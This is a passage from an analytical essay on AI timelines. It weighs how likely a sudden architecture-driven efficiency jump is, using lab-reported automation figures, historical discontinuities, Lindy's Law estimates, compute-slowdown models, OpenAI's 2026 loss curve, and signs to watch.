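Cunningham and colleagues make a similar distinction. They expect AI systems to help most where checking an improvement takes few resources, such as making a model faster to run, and less where it takes many, such as redesigning the architecture. This could produce a growth spurt that soon ends. For example, suppose two parts of a training process each use half the compute, and AI systems can improve only one. Cutting that part's compute by a factor of ten cuts the total by a factor of about 1.8, and further improvements to that part can't cut the total by more than a factor of 2.

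They also think a narrow search could have a broad result. A system that was only trying to improve benchmark scores might find a learning method that needs little data and keeps updating the model while it works. Patel's question is therefore a reason to think a long series of improvements to transformers is more likely to come first, but it doesn't rule out the discovery.

### What AI systems contributed by 2026

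The most detailed figures on automated research come from the companies that sell the AI systems. Chan and colleagues, some of whom work at OpenAI and Anthropic, and Cunningham and colleagues collect the following results.

| Measure | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's approved code that AI wrote | From low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026 | Self-reported |
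| Share of Anthropic's R&D work that AI did with only high-level human supervision | From 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August | Self-reported |
| Lines of code merged per Anthropic engineer per day | About 8 times more in the second quarter of 2026 than in 2024 | Self-reported |
| Productivity gain from Claude among Anthropic's technical staff | About 4 times | The staff's own estimate |
| Share of OpenAI's research compute used to run internal coding models | Rose 100-fold in the six months to July 2026 | Self-reported |
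| Productivity gain among technical workers more generally | 1.4 to 2 times | The workers' own estimates, in a METR survey |

These numbers show rapid adoption, but more code doesn't necessarily mean more discoveries. If AI had done 26% of the work instantly and people had needed as long as before for the rest, research would have been only 1.35 times as fast. The effect could be larger, because AI also helps people with the other 74%.

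*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this problem. In the model, better technology lets each chip do more research and reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. Because the tasks depend on one another, adding more copies of an AI researcher helps less and less unless that share shrinks too. An architecture that only reduced the compute needed to run AI researchers would therefore speed up the loop less than one that also let them take over new kinds of work. The model leaves out the compute needed for experiments, so it can't be used to answer that objection.

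Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether the loop can already sustain itself. They measured capability on the ECI and reasoned roughly as follows:

1. A new model scores one point higher and increases research effort by some percentage.
2. With a return of 1, efficiency eventually rises by the same percentage.
3. A 15% rise in efficiency adds about one more point to the index.

So each point has to increase research effort by about 15% to produce another point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. If AI now makes research four times faster, as Anthropic's staff estimate, the gain is about 9% per point, enough to produce only about 0.6 of another point. The team thinks the fourfold figure is probably too high, and it comes from a survey about a different model,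 Claude Mythos Preview.

The 15% threshold is uncertain too. It assumes that ten times more training compute adds 15 points, which matches the result for Llama 2. With the 8 points found for Llama 3.1, the threshold would be 29%. If the return to research were 1.9, the highest of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, the threshold would fall to about 8%, and the loop might already sustain itself. The steady rise of the ECI suggests that the loop doesn't sustain itself yet. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to grow, because recent models have helped researchers much more than early ones did.

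More direct evidence comes from a METR experiment on the contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Each 1% improvement in speed costs about $2,500 in human labour. AI agents found their first improvements much more cheaply, but their progress roughly stopped after they had spent a few thousand dollars on a run. The agents' result comes from a single run, and later models or a better set-up could change it. Still, it is some evidence against the idea that a developer could find a new architecture simply by running millions of today's agents.

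Other tests show similarly mixed results. In an internal Anthropic comparison from April 2026, Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time, up from 50% for the models of 2025. AI systems have also found a better solution than people to one AI safety research problem, and an automated system wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop, where standards can be lower than at the main conference. On well-defined optimisation problems, models usually beat people given 8 to 40 hours. They do much worse at complex debugging, which a new architecture would need a lot of. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can finish in hours or days.

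## Estimating how likely the jump is and how far it would shorten timelines

In fair comparisons, recent designs have cut training compute by at most about a factor of two, and nobody has shown that AI systems can find a much bigger saving. Estimates of the chance of a hundredfold gain must therefore rely on indirect evidence, such as how often other technologies have improved suddenly and how long AI has gone between major discoveries.

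### How often other technologies have jumped

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) covers 38 measures of technological progress, such as the height of the tallest building and the power of explosives. It measures the size of a jump in years of progress at the previous rate. For example, suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year. If an invention has now raised it to 800, it has made 100 years of progress in 5 years, so the jump is 95 years.

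Of the 38 trends, 20 had at least one jump of more than ten years and 15 had one of more than a hundred. Many of these jumps appear in patchy historical data. Only ten events caused a jump of more than a hundred years that clearly broke from the earlier trend. AI Impacts chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so these numbers are closer to an upper limit than to an average. Even so, a trend had only about a 0.1% chance per year of a clear hundred-year jump.

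Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes the ten events and suggests causes for most of them. Five are shown here.

| Event | Improvement | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | From about 2 times the power of TNT, by weight, to about 4,500 times | A newly discovered source of energy and a huge investment |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | About 4 times faster than the fastest liner | Planes had been getting faster for years, and finally had the range |
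| First intercontinental missile | Moscow to New York in 24 minutes instead of 14 hours | A missile that can fly that far has to be very fast |
| Superconductor discovered in 1987 | Worked at over 90 kelvin, when the record had been around 30 | A new class of materials that theory had seemed to rule out |
| The ship *Great Eastern* | About 5 times heavier than any earlier ship | One engineer's ambition, with little demand for the ship |

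The flight and the missile are the closest parallels to a new architecture. Planes improved steadily for 16 years without affecting the transatlantic record, then beat it by a wide margin once they could cross the ocean. A new kind of learner could likewise improve for years on toy problems before it did anything that language models can't. Grace points out that someone who had followed rocket speeds could have predicted the jump the missile made.

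A jump in AI capability would have to be enormous to pass the ten-year test because AI already improves so quickly. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, ten years of progress is a roughly 600-billion-fold gain, and a millionfold gain equals only five years. A fourfold gain equals six months, whereas the fourfold improvement from the transatlantic flight equaled more than a century of progress in ocean travel.

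The study's two AI trends, chess programs and image recognition, contained no ten-year jumps. However, chess programs were four years ahead of their trend at one point in 2008, and the image-recognition network AlexNet was a few years ahead of its trend, which was very short. Jumps of several years may therefore be fairly common in AI, but the study doesn't give their frequency.

Jumps also tended to coincide with lasting changes in the speed of progress. Fifteen trends had a sharp change in their growth rate, and in fourteen of them at least one such change came with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. The pattern fits the arrival of reasoning models, after which the best scores rose faster.

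### How long AI has gone without a comparable discovery

In May 2026, Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, estimated the chance of a new paradigm from the age of past discoveries. He was answering people who say that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can, needs a new paradigm and must therefore be far away. He used Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted t years will probably last about as long again. If the last major advance came t years ago, the chance of another within T years is

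T/(T + t)

This follows from assuming that today is a random moment in the gap between two advances. The share of the gap that has already passed is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. The next advance comes within T years only if that share is above t/(T + t), which has probability T/(T + t).

| Last comparable advance | Years ago | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | Chance within four years |
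|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models (2024) | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 67% |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 31% |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 20% |
| Multi-layer neural networks (1967) | 59 | 20 years | 59 years | 6% |

The result depends heavily on which discoveries count as comparable. Alexander uses the transformer and deep learning, but his list of landmarks also includes reasoning models, which brought only about 16 months of progress at once.

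Counting years also leaves out how much research happens in each one. If research effort grows by 20% a year and discoveries depend on the total effort, the field would do more research in the next four years than in the past nine, and the 31% estimate would rise to 57%. But the remaining discoveries may be harder to make. Alexander thinks these two effects usually cancel out, but he expects AI to progress faster than his formula implies because the number of researchers is growing unusually quickly and AI will soon help them.

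More basically, a single unfinished gap is very weak evidence about how often such advances happen. The completed gaps on Alexander's list since 1967 range from 2 to 43 years. The formula is so uninformative that it implies a 10% chance that the next advance is more than 81 years away.

More direct evidence suggests a slower pace. Patel and Han found that, in small training runs, published changes to models between 2019 and 2025 cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.7, while better data cut it by a factor of 12. At that pace, model changes would take about 21 years to produce a hundredfold gain. These results cover a period without a breakthrough, so they don't rule out a future one.

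An advance as important as the transformer also might not bring a hundredfold gain, since estimates of the transformer's own gain when it appeared range from about 7 to 77 times. A 31% chance of a hundredfold gain within four years is therefore a generous estimate. Ryan Greenblatt gives a lower estimate, about a 10% chance that a jump worth at least two years of progress happens before AI can fully automate AI research.

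### How much the dates would move

A hundredfold gain equals 1.7 years of progress at the present pace. If it has a 31% chance of arriving within four years, it brings the average forecast forward by 0.31 × 1.7, or about half a year. With a 10% chance, it brings the forecast forward by two months.

There is a 69% chance that the dates don't move and a 31% chance that they move by up to 1.7 years, minus the time developers need to adopt the new method, so that average doesn't describe either outcome.

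The average is even more misleading if there is a small chance of a much larger gain. Adding a 3% chance of a millionfold gain, which would shorten timelines by 5.1 years, adds less than two months to the average. But if that gain happened, governments and safety researchers would lose about five years of expected preparation time. Existing chips could also run 10,000 times more copies of the AI than after a hundredfold gain, if the compute needed to run it fell as much as the compute needed to train it. Someone who planned for AI arriving eight months early, as the average suggests, would be badly unprepared for this outcome.

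The effect also depends on how far away a milestone is, so a new architecture matters little to forecasts for 2027 but a great deal to forecasts for 2050. With t at 9, the formula gives only a 10% chance that the discovery comes within a year, and developers would then need another six months to two years to adopt it. The chance that the discovery comes within 24 years is 73%.

### What slower compute growth would do

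Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, studied a force that would push dates later. They forecast METR's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks, measured in human working time, that AI systems complete half the time. Their argument has four steps:

1. The time horizon depends on effective compute, and so on both training compute and methods.
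2. Methods improve through experiments, which also need compute.
3. Compute for training and compute for experiments grow at about the same rate.
4. If compute growth halves, growth in the time horizon therefore halves too.

As a check, they compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The time horizon rose with training compute at a similar rate in both, although it levelled off slightly at the highest levels of compute.

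Under OpenAI's 2025 spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028, the model implies that AI systems would reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. An 80% success rate would come seven years later than on the old trend. The delays would be longer if extra compute also brings diminishing returns.

These delays are several times longer than the 1.7 years that a hundredfold gain would save. But the model assumes that only compute limits research, which rules out a software intelligence explosion. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that introduced the time horizon, predicts a milder slowdown because developers would invest more in better methods.

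If physical compute grew more slowly, developers could make up the difference by adopting a more efficient architecture in stages, without causing a visible jump in capability. The table shows how long a hundredfold efficiency gain could keep effective compute growing at its present rate of 15-fold a year.

| Growth in physical compute | If methods still improve threefold a year | If methods slow down along with compute |
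|---|---|---|
| 2.2 times a year (half the present rate, on a logarithmic scale) | 5.7 years | 3.4 years |
| 1.6 times a year (better chips only) | 4.0 years | 2.4 years |

A chart of AI capability would rise steadily through all those years, so a smooth trend doesn't prove that efficiency is improving smoothly. Training compute has to be checked separately. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10^26 FLOP. That is under a fifth of the estimate for Grok 4 in 2025. Anthropic's largest models may have used more.

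### The fall in OpenAI's loss in 2026

OpenAI's pre-training results already show what looks like a sudden jump. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki published the loss of the company's models on a sample of its own code. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and is now below 0.8. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. At the new rate, the loss falls as far in nine months as it would have in more than five years at the old rate.

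The most likely explanation doesn't involve a new architecture. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then applied two years of ordinary research at once, on hardware that had grown in the meantime. If gw is right, this is a real example of an overhang. Pachocki likewise attributes most of the change to long-term investment in research and compute, and a smaller part to automation. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* reports Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact.

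Overall capability didn't jump ahead by five years, because the old rate of improvement in loss was a poor measure of progress. The loss of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while reinforcement learning made them much stronger. Kaplan (2026), responding for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, said that loss leaves out this stage of training. IT之家 reports figures from him in which GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 scores over 15 points higher on Anthropic's version of the ECI.

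Pachocki thinks a larger change could follow. When OpenAI gave open mathematics problems to a model with a loss of about 0.76, the model began to produce major results one after another. Pachocki says a similar "avalanche" of advances in pre-training is conceivable as soon as 2027, and notes that deep learning researchers have often missed simple ideas for years.

The comparison with mathematics has become stronger. Inc. Russia reports that on 20 November an Anthropic mathematician published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written with Claude, and that it has passed the main independent technical checks. The institute that offers a prize for solving the problem hasn't yet accepted the proof. Byrnes had used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem that might have a simple solution nobody has found, although the original version of this proof ran to 17 million lines of code. A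 computer can check such a proof, whereas a new training method needs experiments, as Pachocki acknowledges.

### Whether current forecasts include a new paradigm

The shortest forecasts don't depend on a new paradigm. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They define this as the point when a company would rather use automated researchers alone than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also see a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

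Their main reason is a METR estimate that Anthropic is now improving AI about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI does part of the research. In their August forecasts, even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance of an AI-driven speed-up this large by November.

The AI Futures Project's forecast allows for changes in compute and methods. Its model extrapolates the overall rate of improvement, so in effect it includes the average contribution of past breakthroughs. It also assumes that compute grows more slowly in later years, which pushes the late end of the forecast later, as one of the forecasters explained in a reply to a reader. But the personal adjustments listed in the project's August update don't include one for a new architecture. Eli Lifland moves his dates later to allow for unknown problems with the model and for data shortages.

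Others have also shortened their timelines. Inc. Russia reports that Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, raised his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%. Paul Christiano, who made the best-known case for gradual change, now expects very rapid progress soon, according to *Quickly, There's No Time*. The article's own estimate of the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat under 50%.

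The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave a much later median date for AGI, 2050, in a survey in April and May 2026, before METR's estimate (Lee, 2026, *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*). The panel used a demanding definition of AGI, under which the AI must outperform top professionals at non-physical work for no more than five times the human cost. We can't tell from the median alone how much weight the experts gave to a new paradigm.

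The recent record is some evidence against such late dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. AI experts underestimated progress, but by less than the general public and superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events). However, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that benchmarks exaggerate progress. Its evidence is that the length of real research tasks AI can reliably complete inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the popular forecasts implied.

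Sceptics such as Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus think AGI requires a new paradigm. LeCun thinks the first AGI may still use deep learning but won't be a language model, while Marcus expects it to combine deep learning with something else. If they are right, discovering the new paradigm would remove the main obstacle to AGI instead of saving 1.7 years, and forecasting AGI mostly means forecasting when somebody will make that discovery. Alexander's formula gives a 25% chance of the discovery within three to five years. Byrnes, who shares their doubts about language models, guessed in 2025 that AGI was 5 to 25 years away.

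### Signs to watch

Loss curves are now one of the best early signs, but developers test their models on different data, so outsiders can compare a company's results only with its own earlier ones. Outsiders also need to know the training compute to tell a better method from a bigger training run. Pachocki expects further major capabilities to appear at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. At the 2026 rate, OpenAI would go from 0.76 to that range in about half a year.

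| Sign | What it would change |
|---|---|
| A developer's loss falls steeply without a matching rise in compute | A large efficiency gain would be more likely, and delayed scaling a less likely explanation |
| Outsiders train a new design at several sizes, and it improves faster with compute than a well-tuned transformer | The gain could be much larger at full scale than in small tests |
| The best ECI score rises by about 24 points within months, instead of 14 in a year | A developer may already be using a hundredfold gain, so forecasts should move forward by more than a year |
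| Compute growth slows but the ECI keeps rising at the same rate | Better methods are making up the difference, so the projected delays of four to seven years would shrink |
| An AI system designs a change to pre-training that gives a large gain at full scale | Pachocki's avalanche would be more likely, and estimates based on the age of past discoveries would be too slow |
| AI systems complete much longer real research tasks inside companies | Forecasts for 2027 would be more credible, with or without a new architecture |
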